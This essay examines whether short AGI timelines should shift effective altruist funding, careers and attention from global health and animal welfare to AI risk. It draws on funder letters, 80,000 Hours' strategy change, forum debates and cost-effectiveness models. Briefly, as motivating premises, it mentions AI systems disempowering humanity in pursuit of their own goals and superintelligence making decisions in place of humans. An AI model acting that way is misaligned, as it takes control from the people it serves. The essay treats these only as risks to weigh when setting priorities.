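# Should short AGI timelines shift effective altruist resources away from global health and animal welfare?

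## How effective altruists divide money and attention among causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members concentrate on three cause areas, which are broad problems that donors and workers can choose to address. Global health includes malaria nets, vaccines and cash for very poor households. Animal welfare is largely about farm animals, especially the billions of chickens on factory farms. The third area, global catastrophic risk, covers pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, which has become its leading concern. Many people working in this area want to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Some are longtermists, who believe that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority,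 or the most important one.

More and more effective altruists have short timelines. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, to arrive probably within about a decade, often by around 2030. Definitions vary, and some forecasters prefer to speak of transformative AI, which changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder linked to the movement. He spent most of his career there on global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent AI progress much more accurately than he had. The dispute is over whether people who have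 changed their minds in this way should also move resources from global health and animal welfare to AI.

Effective altruist resources include money, careers and the attention of shared organisations, and each can shift without the others. Donations come from a few very rich people and from many ordinary ones, such as those who pledge a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. Donors can redirect their money in a day, but careers take years to redirect, and a malaria researcher may have little to offer an AI laboratory. The organisations that all the causes share run conferences, teach introductory courses and advise newcomers. In 2025 one of them, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, chose to concentrate on AGI, which did not in itself take money away from malaria nets.

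According to *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, the effective altruism movement began with global health and added the other two areas later, partly because of the research that happened to be available and the cities and universities where early members lived. The division into three areas did not come from a systematic comparison. Most funders still set a budget for each cause and then look for the best grants within it, so arguments about priorities tend to become arguments about what share of the budget each cause should get.

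### The worry of 2015, and what followed

The journalist Dylan Matthews gave the best-known early warning that AI would crowd out help for the poor. Matthews attended a conference on Google's campus in 2015 and wrote about it for Vox, in an article that NextBillion republished as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews wrote that effective altruism had started out mostly as a fight against global poverty and was turning into a way to fund computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised the diagnosis that a movement dominated by white men from the technology industry had come to favour the problems such men find interesting. According to the extracts in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), people at the conference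 argued that even a minute reduction in AI risk beats poverty relief because 10^52 future people might depend on it, and Matthews replied that one could defend just about anything that way. Some effective altruists answered in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the criticisms deserved to be taken seriously, but that the movement had always been about challenging received wisdom.

Eleven years later, AI has become a much larger priority, but global health still receives the most money. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* estimates that about 50% of the money moved by the movement's funders and fundraisers goes to global health, about 30% to global catastrophic risks (up from about 20% in 2024) and about 10% to animal welfare. These figures are rough and were compiled with help from the AI model Claude. About 80% of the money passes through two organisations, Coefficient Giving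 and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It is less clear whether global health funding has fallen in absolute terms. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* saw a steady decline in total grants since 2022, all of it due to global health, while other areas held steady or grew. Another pointed out that the data omitted about $155 million of GiveWell's expected grants, enough to change many of the conclusions.

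The argument for AI has changed too. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and thinks it could go badly wrong can be alarmed without appealing to 10^52 future people or a minute probability, since the people at risk are alive today. Matthews joined Coefficient Giving in 2025 to work on its fund for housing, science and economic growth. Critics have continued to suspect effective altruists of self-interest since the Vox article. In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* charged that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

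### Why the largest funder does not choose one cause

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It splits that money according to worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several plausible moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving everything to the one judged best. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, explained the reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016).

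Karnofsky started with the case against dividing money among causes. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, which distributes malaria nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caged eggs spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar spent on the campaigns buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, while a dollar spent on nets buys a hundredth of a human year. Someone who values the two kinds of year equally must conclude that the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good. Someone who values a human year 10 to 100 times as highly still finds them 100 to 1,000 times better, and someone who thinks hens do not matter morally finds them worthless. Because hardly any set of values makes the two causes equally good, one is probably far better than the other,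 and a funder who wants to do the most good should apparently guess which one and give it everything. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause does not go bankrupt, and Karnofsky accepted that Open Philanthropy should be willing to run that risk.

Karnofsky chose to diversify anyway, for two reasons. First, he doubted the estimates. Reasonable people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it, and he could imagine coming to favour any of several after more thought. All things considered, he placed them "in the same ballpark of expected value". Second, he expected diminishing returns. In areas such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he thought some tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities, and beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

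Together these make it better to spread the money, even for someone who cares only about expected value. Suppose ten worldviews get equal budgets, and nine produce one unit of good each while the best produces five, for a total of fourteen. If giving all ten budgets to the best one only doubles its output, the total is ten. Under the same assumptions, concentration wins once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky conceded that a lead of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. For anyone who thinks short timelines have given AI a lead that large, this argument gives no reason to keep funding the other causes.

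The figure for diminishing returns is also out of date, because it described a field with very few researchers. According to Berger's letter, by early 2025 technical work on AI safety no longer lacked promising lines of research, and money and talent had become the main bottlenecks. If so, returns in AI fall off later than they did in 2016, which weakens the case for spreading resources across causes.

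Karnofsky's second argument does not need a common scale of good. If people with irreconcilable values had to agree on how to use resources before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the others should put some of it into each person's favourite cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would give up perhaps half of what funding only their own cause would have achieved, but the others would gain far more than that, judged by their own values. Dividing resources also has practical benefits, because a funder with experienced staff in several fields can expand quickly in any of them when its views change and can advise donors who do not share its best guess.

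The principle is meant for large funders. Karnofsky did not think it made sense for an individual giving $100, or even $100,000, a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. An individual donor with short timelines can therefore give everything to AI safety without contradicting the principle.

Coefficient Giving's current explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, keeps most of this but relies more on incommensurability, the idea that the worldviews can't be compared on a shared scale. It lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" view. The funder says it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each one overall. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard, and says it might choose differently if one worldview came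 to dominate overwhelmingly.

The philosopher Richard Chappell likes the practice of dividing resources among worldviews, but he thinks the usual list of worldviews is a poor defence of it. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, he argues that only a different account of them can justify substantial support for ordinary global health charities, given the competition from both animal welfare and existential risk. That seems right as far as the 2016 arithmetic goes, since global health loses most easily in a direct comparison of estimates.

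### How it sets budgets, and what it publishes

In 2016 Karnofsky described the method as rough. The organisation funded a cause until returns fell sharply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. It compared grants with giving the cash to poor people when it could, and otherwise staff asked whether a grant would noticeably strengthen the field. For causes that looked especially promising or neglected, it accepted "reasonably strong" grants instead of requiring "very strong" ones.

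Berger's 2026 letter describes something closer to an economist's rule, based on marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average so far. Each fund has a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. If the next dollar would do more good in one area than in another, money should move there until the returns are equal. The funder has tried to do this within causes and "sometimes across" them. Equalising returns across causes requires a common scale, and the explainer describes the existence of one as doubtful. The split between causes remains a matter of judgement, and the explainer says there is no precise formula.

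Outsiders can see only part of how the money is divided. The explainer attaches no percentages to its four worldviews, although Open Philanthropy once published the budget ranges it expected for each focus area. Many grants appear in public databases, but Coefficient Giving withholds some where publication could put people at risk. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside tally, was compiled without knowing how much the unpublished AI safety grants came to.

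According to the letter, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and over 50% more than the year before. Its technical AI safety team raised its grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That team alone accounted for about 15% of the total, so AI's share was at least that large. Nearly every fund began 2026 with a higher budget, but Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff would spend time helping to start organisations that could absorb much larger sums later. In July 2026 the funder raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. By September it was on track to give away $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

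### What members would prefer

A few funders decide where the money goes, but the 2024 EA Survey, with about 1,850 responses, gives a picture of opinion in the wider movement. Respondents rated each cause on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks were a top priority for 35% of respondents, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21%, and biosecurity for 15%. About 70% put AI risks at or near the top of the scale, and about 70% did so for global health and poverty.

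Respondents also divided the movement's resources directly, giving on average about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Compared with the estimate of actual spending, the largest proportional gap is for animals, which get less than half the share respondents want for them. Catastrophic risks get roughly the share respondents want.

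Highly engaged respondents allotted 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, compared with 29.7% and 45.8% among less engaged respondents. Highly engaged people are presumably the most likely to staff the movement's shared organisations, so those organisations may lean further toward AI than the membership does.

Global health was the clear favourite in the first survey, in 2015. Ratings for most causes rose to a peak in 2020 and have since diverged. Only AI risks and animal welfare have risen since 2022, so AI has not gained at the expense of animals, at least in members' ratings. By 2024, AI was rated as highly as global health. Growing support for longtermism does not explain AI's rise, because agreement with longtermism fell very slightly over the same two years. People who rate AI highly do give much more to the longtermist category, but the survey defined that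 category to include global catastrophic risks, so someone who fears a disaster within ten years would choose it too. All these answers predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026 that impressed Berger, and support for AI as a cause may well be higher now.

### The expected AI fortunes

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at $79 billion, using the last private share price. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing, which does not specify when the founders will give or to whom.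 Roughly half the staff take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The most quoted forecast of this new giving comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that it would total at least $37 billion a year. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites Ransohoff's full range as $37 billion to $100 billion. The lower figure assumes about $370 billion in charitable assets, held mainly by the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic, and annual spending of 10% of that total. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger rounded this to $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends, and stressed that both assumptions could be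 far off because the assets depend on the share prices of two volatile companies and the rate of giving is unprecedented.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in the same discussion that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion yields $4 billion to $6 billion a year, compared with $20 billion at 5%, the minimum payout for private foundations. Reich also saw a case for a higher figure, because donors who expect AGI within ten years have reason to spend before it comes. Much of the money may also go to other things. About half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and Berger expects the new donors to defer to organisations like his own in well under half of cases.

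Charities outside AI are nonetheless preparing for more money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment for a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need, and Pollard reports that the head of Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. They have reason to prepare, because their income could rise even if most new donors put AI first. For example, if effective altruists give $1 billion and 30% goes to AI, other causes receive $700 million. If the total then triples and AI's share doubles to 60%, other causes receive $1.2 billion, about 70% more than before, even though their share has fallen from 70% to 40%.

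Growth of this kind reduces the conflict over donations but doesn't end it. Coefficient Giving still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews, according to Berger's letter. Careers and attention are more limited than money. According to the same letter, grantmakers' time is already scarce, and some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire can instead earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

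## The case for putting AI first, and the dispute over shared organisations

Effective altruists who want AI to come first mostly rely on some version of one argument. 80,000 Hours (2026) sets out a version in its current strategy, and with the steps slightly rearranged it goes like this:

1. AGI may arrive within years. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive work, such as scientific research and running a business, will probably exist by 2040 and could come much sooner. This premise is itself a claim about timelines.
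2. The outcome could be catastrophic or extremely good. AI systems might disempower humanity in pursuit of their own goals, or help a small group to seize power, but they might also bring unprecedented prosperity. None of this depends on the date.
3. The choices people make before AGI arrives matter most, because the laws, norms and institutions around it are still taking shape. This depends heavily on timelines. If AGI were sixty years away, people who understood it better could make most of those choices later.
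4. Few people work on the problem: a few thousand, compared with millions on more conventional social issues. The number is the same whatever the timelines, but short ones leave less time for others to join.
5. So the next worker or dollar does the most good there.

The fifth statement might not be true even if the first four are, because a problem can be enormous, urgent and neglected and still be one that an extra person can do nothing about. 80,000 Hours argues that AI risk is tractable while governments are still writing the rules. Geoffrey Miller denied this in a comment on *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025). He saw no credible path to safe AGI in the time available, and thought that young effective altruists who joined AI companies to make them safer had only made the AI race look respectable. Arden Koehler, who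 leads the 80,000 Hours website, was much less pessimistic, and replied that working out how to enforce a long pause would also count as helping AGI go well.

Timelines affect the ranking of causes less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours has put AI risk first since 2016, when most of its staff expected AGI much later than they do now. Shorter timelines led it to give AI nearly all its new effort. They also favour work that produces results quickly, which can count against slower routes into AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives the example of a 20-year-old student who needs three years of preparation before contributing to AI safety. A student who started in 2025 would be ready in 2028, leaving a few years of work if AGI arrives when MacAskill expects it and almost none if it arrives sooner.

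### How soon forecasters expect AGI

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

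The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047.

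The definitions account for part of the gap. An AI could match a typical person at most mental tasks for years before any AI beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and novelists at their own jobs. But the definitions seem unlikely to account for twenty years. The panel answered in April and May, about six months before Hassabis and Legg gave their estimates. Hassabis and Legg also know about work inside their company that outsiders have not seen, though people who have spent their careers trying to build AGI may be inclined to think it is close.

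80,000 Hours falls somewhere in between. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, says it mainly uses DeepMind researchers' definition of AGI, an AI that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In March 2025 it called AGI by 2030 plausible. According to a footnote in its own site's version of the announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" after January 2026. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

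Berger admitted in March 2026 that people with short timelines had made better predictions than he had. This is a reason to trust them on how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence that AI will be dangerous. The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, similarly wrote in the discussion of the 80,000 Hours decision that timelines had shortened, but that it was not obvious whether the case for AGI as an existential risk had become stronger or weaker.

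Whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2048 also matters more to a donor deciding where to send this year's money than to someone starting a career. A person who starts work in 2026 will probably still be working in 2050, so even the panel's median dates for very capable AI fall within that person's career.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

In March 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI. This also changed the way many future effective altruists would first encounter the movement, because 80,000 Hours is one of the movement's main sources of new members. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey named it as important in their getting involved, more than named any other factor.

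80,000 Hours and Bowerman argued that AGI might come by 2030, that laws and norms were not yet settled, and that the organisation could help people to act before they were. It did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. Their evidence for short timelines included a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. David Mathers objected that an AI could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person, without being able to replace a human worker. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said they had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

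The change affected articles most. 80,000 Hours stopped writing new articles on topics unrelated to AGI, though pandemics and nuclear war still qualify where they bear on it. Older articles stayed online in less prominent places. The podcast team planned to devote about 80% of episodes to AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. Luisa Rodriguez, who had covered invertebrate welfare and global health on the podcast, was "very sad" to cover such topics less but endorsed the decision.

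Advisers had already favoured applicants interested in AI. They still spoke to people who wanted to work on other causes, such as animal welfare, but set a higher bar for anyone not mainly interested in AI. Raising the bar overall cut the number of calls by about 20%. The job board kept listing jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Staff automated more of the search for those jobs and relied on evaluators such as GiveWell, which left more time for AI roles but made staff more likely to miss less established charities.

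80,000 Hours still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it concluded that another problem was more pressing. It also still teaches readers of its career guide to compare causes for themselves. In September 2026, the menu above its article *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed factory farming and global health among the "core problems", but only AI careers had their own heading.

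80,000 Hours has grown since the decision. The first long video on its new YouTube channel, about a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, had reached 5.1 million views by the time of the review. People had already spent more than twice as many hours with its material in 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. According to its *Half-year update*, it reached 50 staff soon afterwards and added two chapters on AI to a new edition of its career guide, planned for May 2026. That month Koehler advertised eight more positions and said staff capacity was one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

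In the notes to its podcast episode *We're updating our career advice for the strangest time in history* (2026), 80,000 Hours warned that the window for influencing the future could be closing fast. By November it was also addressing people who would never change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) urged the general public to press governments for more careful AI development. A larger audience does not show that the decision to put AI first was right, since the aim is to reduce risk. The earlier review also gives some reason for caution about audience figures, because 80,000 Hours cut its advertising spending after finding that the adverts were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough.

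### What critics wanted it to keep

The most popular reply to the announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, came from a commenter called Rockwell, who thought the AI work was valuable but wanted it done under another name. Rockwell argued that 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust, search rankings and a well-known brand as an adviser on many causes, and that smaller projects could not quickly replace it. Rockwell added that short timelines make some other work more urgent. If transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics need to do their best work now, and somebody should still be reducing human and animal suffering in the time left.

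Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that a separate site was still possible. But Fenwick said the organisation had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, and that the existing website did not reflect how urgent 80,000 Hours thought AI was. Fenwick agreed that work on present suffering was "incredibly valuable" and should continue, and claimed only that 80,000 Hours' own next efforts would do more good on AI.

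Jakob Lohmar, another commenter, summarised Rockwell's case. He wrote that the movement should have one organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should stay as it was because it is best placed to fill that role. Another commenter, Jason, replied that the same reasoning works for AI, because the movement also needs a strong adviser on AI careers and 80,000 Hours was best placed to become one quickly. On this view, the decision depends on which gap someone else could fill sooner. Jason thought that a natural monopoly, such as the EA Forum, has a special duty to serve everyone, but that career advice isn't a natural monopoly. Probably Good already advised people across several causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animals, though both were much smaller.

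zdgroff's objection went deeper, because zdgroff also thought AI was probably the most pressing issue. There was enough uncertainty about the top cause, zdgroff argued, that a central organisation which sets the tone for the community should not put everything into one. There was a practical worry too: in a survey, about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have become involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause.

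Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours wanted institutions to act on their beliefs and was glad that 80,000 Hours had done so. Messinger also listed several ways the decision could be a mistake, including damage to the movement's intellectual life ("eating the seed corn"). Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. Koehler also argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good overall.

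The change affected university groups immediately. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said the group asked students who finished its introductory course to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. The organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting it as advice on every cause, and now expected to stop. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested offering students a choice of advisers and recommending its materials with a note about their focus. Messinger hoped that being open about the focus would make it easier to opt in or out. Neel Nanda agreed that this was more honest than only appearing open to other causes. That is hard to dispute, but students who haven't chosen a cause would still need another adviser.

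A commenter, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit to reversing the change if short timelines proved wrong. For example, it could promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated level, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had already promised to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. In its May 2026 strategy, it says it would change if AI were no longer the top problem, but gives no date or benchmark. By then it had moved its forecast somewhat later without broadening its work. This is consistent with having ranked AI first since 2016, but it makes it hard to say what evidence about timelines would lead 80,000 Hours to return to its broader focus.

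### Principles first

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, chose differently. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, describes its approach as "principles-first", meaning that it promotes the question of how to do the most good, and the tools for answering it, instead of any one cause. Robinson's chief of staff, Oscar Howie, wrote in the same discussion that CEA would keep this approach and try to steadily increase the number of people who apply the principles. Howie thought 80,000 Hours was applying them too, and did not criticise it.

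CEA's approach did not fill the gap in career advice. When a commenter asked CEA to set up a job board and advisory service for all causes, Robinson replied that he wanted these to exist but CEA lacked the staff and infrastructure. He hoped that Probably Good, which was restarting its advising, would take on much of the work.

By October 2025, MacAskill thought the recent drive to grow the movement had been fairly successful, and he found its London conference vibrant. He called the EA Forum underwhelming and reported that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. He supported a principles-first approach in theory but worried that in practice it could become a cover for the "same old cause-areas we always had". He argued that people who follow principles should change their priorities when the world changes, and that they can be neutral between causes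 while still choosing mostly one. He compared this with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back any kind of company but was giving most of its places to AI companies. David Reinstein could not see why a principles-first approach would protect old causes, and asked for a prominent example.

MacAskill also complained that the movement's communications staff played down its interest in AI. But a year later, Abi Olvera (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that the public now knew the movement for saying that AI will kill everyone, which many members do not believe, including some who work on AI safety. Olvera wanted people to hear more about the movement's bednets and support for cheaper housing.

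### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, wrote his proposal for a meeting of the movement's leaders. He had met people in AI safety who thought the movement had done its job and could fade away, and others who wanted it to return to global health, animals and giving. He proposed instead that it take on the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, which he meant to include much more than preventing AI systems from seizing control.

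This would mean adding about ten areas, including whether AI systems can be harmed and what rights they should have, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion, the governance of space, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over economic and political roles. Another is the character of AI systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared shaping this character to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, since AI will advise heads of state and run research projects, and a handful of companies currently decide how it behaves.

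He thinks these areas matter at least as much as technical AI safety and biosecurity, and that far fewer people work on them. AI safety already has fellowships to train newcomers, and some employers offer starting packages of around $1 million a year. The other areas have almost no equivalent, so he expects most people to start elsewhere and move into them later. He suggests that the new areas take up 30% or more of introductory courses and be the main work of about 15% of members at first, rising to 30% or more. He also suggests that about half of online debate be about the transition to a post-AGI society.

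MacAskill kept global health and factory farming on his list of causes, but they are now two of sixteen items, where they used to be two of five. He did not rank the list or mean each item to get equal weight. He wanted people in the older causes to plan for AI too, for instance by asking how the transition could benefit the global poor. He did not want everyone to switch causes. He saw a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years, and was treating his own focus as a plan for the next five.

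The philosopher Toby Ord argued for the broader approach in the comments. He imagined a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a very good future is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%. Halving both risks, to 45% each, would raise it to 55% of 55%, or about 30%, and would probably be easier. So even someone very worried about an AI takeover has reason to work on what comes after, unless avoiding a takeover would settle those problems too. RobertM, another commenter, came close to believing that it would. He expected a superintelligence to make nearly all decisions in place of humans, so that little would matter except making it friendly.

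Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought that some of the new problems might be impossible to solve without a pause of several decades, because they depend on philosophical questions such as what consciousness is. A new profession with a stake in its own solutions could make such a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill answered that shorter delays are very valuable. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching a burst of rapid AI progress from six months to a year helps as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. Wei Dai replied that this reasoning may fail if a good outcome requires solving several problems together, since solving half of them might achieve little.

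Other replies concerned the people who would do the work. A commenter called cb warned that people can easily have no effect or do harm in fields with few mentors and little feedback, and that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Nick Laing thought MacAskill gave too much weight to new ideas and too little to what members were already achieving. GiveWell, for example, had just raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Laing did not want people with years of experience in a cause to leave it too quickly for the next one. MacAskill replied that the aim is to do the most good, not just a lot of it, and that priorities chosen before such rapid change are unlikely to stay right throughout it.

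zdgroff agreed that post-AGI problems deserve more attention, but feared for the other causes if AI took up more than 50% or 60% of the movement's discussion. MacAskill's own figure for online debate was about 50%.

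## Does AI work do more good per dollar than global health or animal welfare?

Advocates of global health can make their case without a forecast. Researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials, which compare places that received nets with places that did not, so donors know roughly how many deaths their money prevents. Charities can return to a village, check whether families still use the nets, and change their methods if they don't. The children who benefit are alive today, and the nets help them regardless of when or whether AGI arrives.

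freedomandutility (2022), in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, asked whether people outside AI took timelines into account. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds nets, replied in a personal capacity that AGI timelines did not matter to the job, which was to make net distributions more efficient and transparent. AGI would affect that work once it arrived, but until then the right thing was to keep helping as many people as possible. This was before ChatGPT, and today's AI may well help to plan a net distribution. That is a reason to use AI in the work, though, rather than to give the work up.

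Three years later, Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, asked why anyone still worked on problems that a superintelligence would solve. One commenter, tobycrisford, answered that even if AGI were certain to come in five years and eradicate every disease, many children would die of malaria first. Health work would therefore keep much of its value, but AI work might still save more people for the same money. Another commenter, simon, did not believe that the next dollar or hour he spent on AGI would have any expected effect on it. The comparison depends largely on whether he is right, and a rough calculation shows how small an effect would be enough to favor AI work.

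### Counting only people alive today

Suppose it costs $5,000 to save a life, a round figure close to GiveWell's estimates for its top charities in recent years. Then $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so $1 billion of AI work saves as many lives in expectation if it reduces the chance of human extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points (200,000 divided by 8.2 billion). Counting years of life instead of lives raises the required reduction to about 0.0037 points, because a child saved from malaria might live another sixty years, while the average person alive today has about forty left.

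Neither figure counts people who are not yet born. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction needs to believe only that $1 billion would eliminate 1/4,000 of that risk, while someone who puts the chance at 0.1% needs to believe it would eliminate 1/40, a much stronger claim.

Nobody can measure a cut of 0.0024 points, because it would save humanity in only about one world out of 41,000, and researchers have only one world to observe. They can test whether a new technique makes an AI system deceive people less often, but they have to guess how much that lowers the chance of extinction. They can't even be sure that a project reduces the risk, since safety work might help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence that the work had helped. In the 2022 discussion, Minh Nguyen imagined an effective altruism movement founded in 1950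 that spent forty years on nuclear war, "with dubious impact", while neglecting other causes. There was no nuclear war in those years, but it is still hard to say how much any particular campaign or treaty helped prevent one.

Shorter AGI timelines make it more likely that people alive today will face dangers from AI, which matters a great deal to a donor who counts only benefits to those people. But a donor whose AGI forecast moves from 2045 to 2030 still needs separate evidence that a particular project would reduce those dangers.

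### Putting three causes on one scale

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on all three causes, built a model that compares them in a single unit, roughly a year of healthy human life. For global health, it used existing estimates from GiveWell and others. For farm animals, it multiplied the number of animals a campaign reaches by the improvement in their lives, then reduced the result according to how likely the species is to be sentient and how much it can suffer or enjoy life compared with a human. For existential risk, it estimated how much a project might lower, or accidentally raise, the chance of disaster, and how many people would live afterwards. Almost every input was uncertain, so the researchers ran the model 150,000 times, drawing the value of each input from a range.

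When the model allowed for a very long future, existential risk work had by far the highest expected value. But the average swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and settled only after billions of runs. Most of the value came from rare cases in which humanity survived for a very long time and spread quickly through space. Rethink Priorities found that including the possibility of fast expansion made the expected value extremely high, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion was.

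The organisation's researchers also tried leaving out the far future by counting only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. They invented twelve existential risk projects, each costing $100 million, that differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how much risk a success would remove. Per $1,000, malaria nets gained about 19 years of healthy life, the weakest risk project gained 13, and the best risk project that the researchers did not dismiss as implausible gained 844. Campaigns to free hens from cages gained the equivalent of 1,132 years for the same money, more than all but three of the risk projects, and the researchers considered those three implausible.

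That result depends heavily on how much weight hens are given. The researchers' main estimate gave a sentient hen, on average, 29% of a human's capacity for welfare. When they lowered this to between 1% and 4%, the campaigns gained 73 years per $1,000, still nearly four times as much as nets, but ten of the twelve risk projects did better than the campaigns. On these figures, $1 billion of risk reduction matches nets if it lowers the risk by roughly 0.002 percentage points, close to the simple calculation above. To match the hen campaigns at the higher weight, it has to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cares about animals therefore needs to be much more optimistic about AI work to prefer it.

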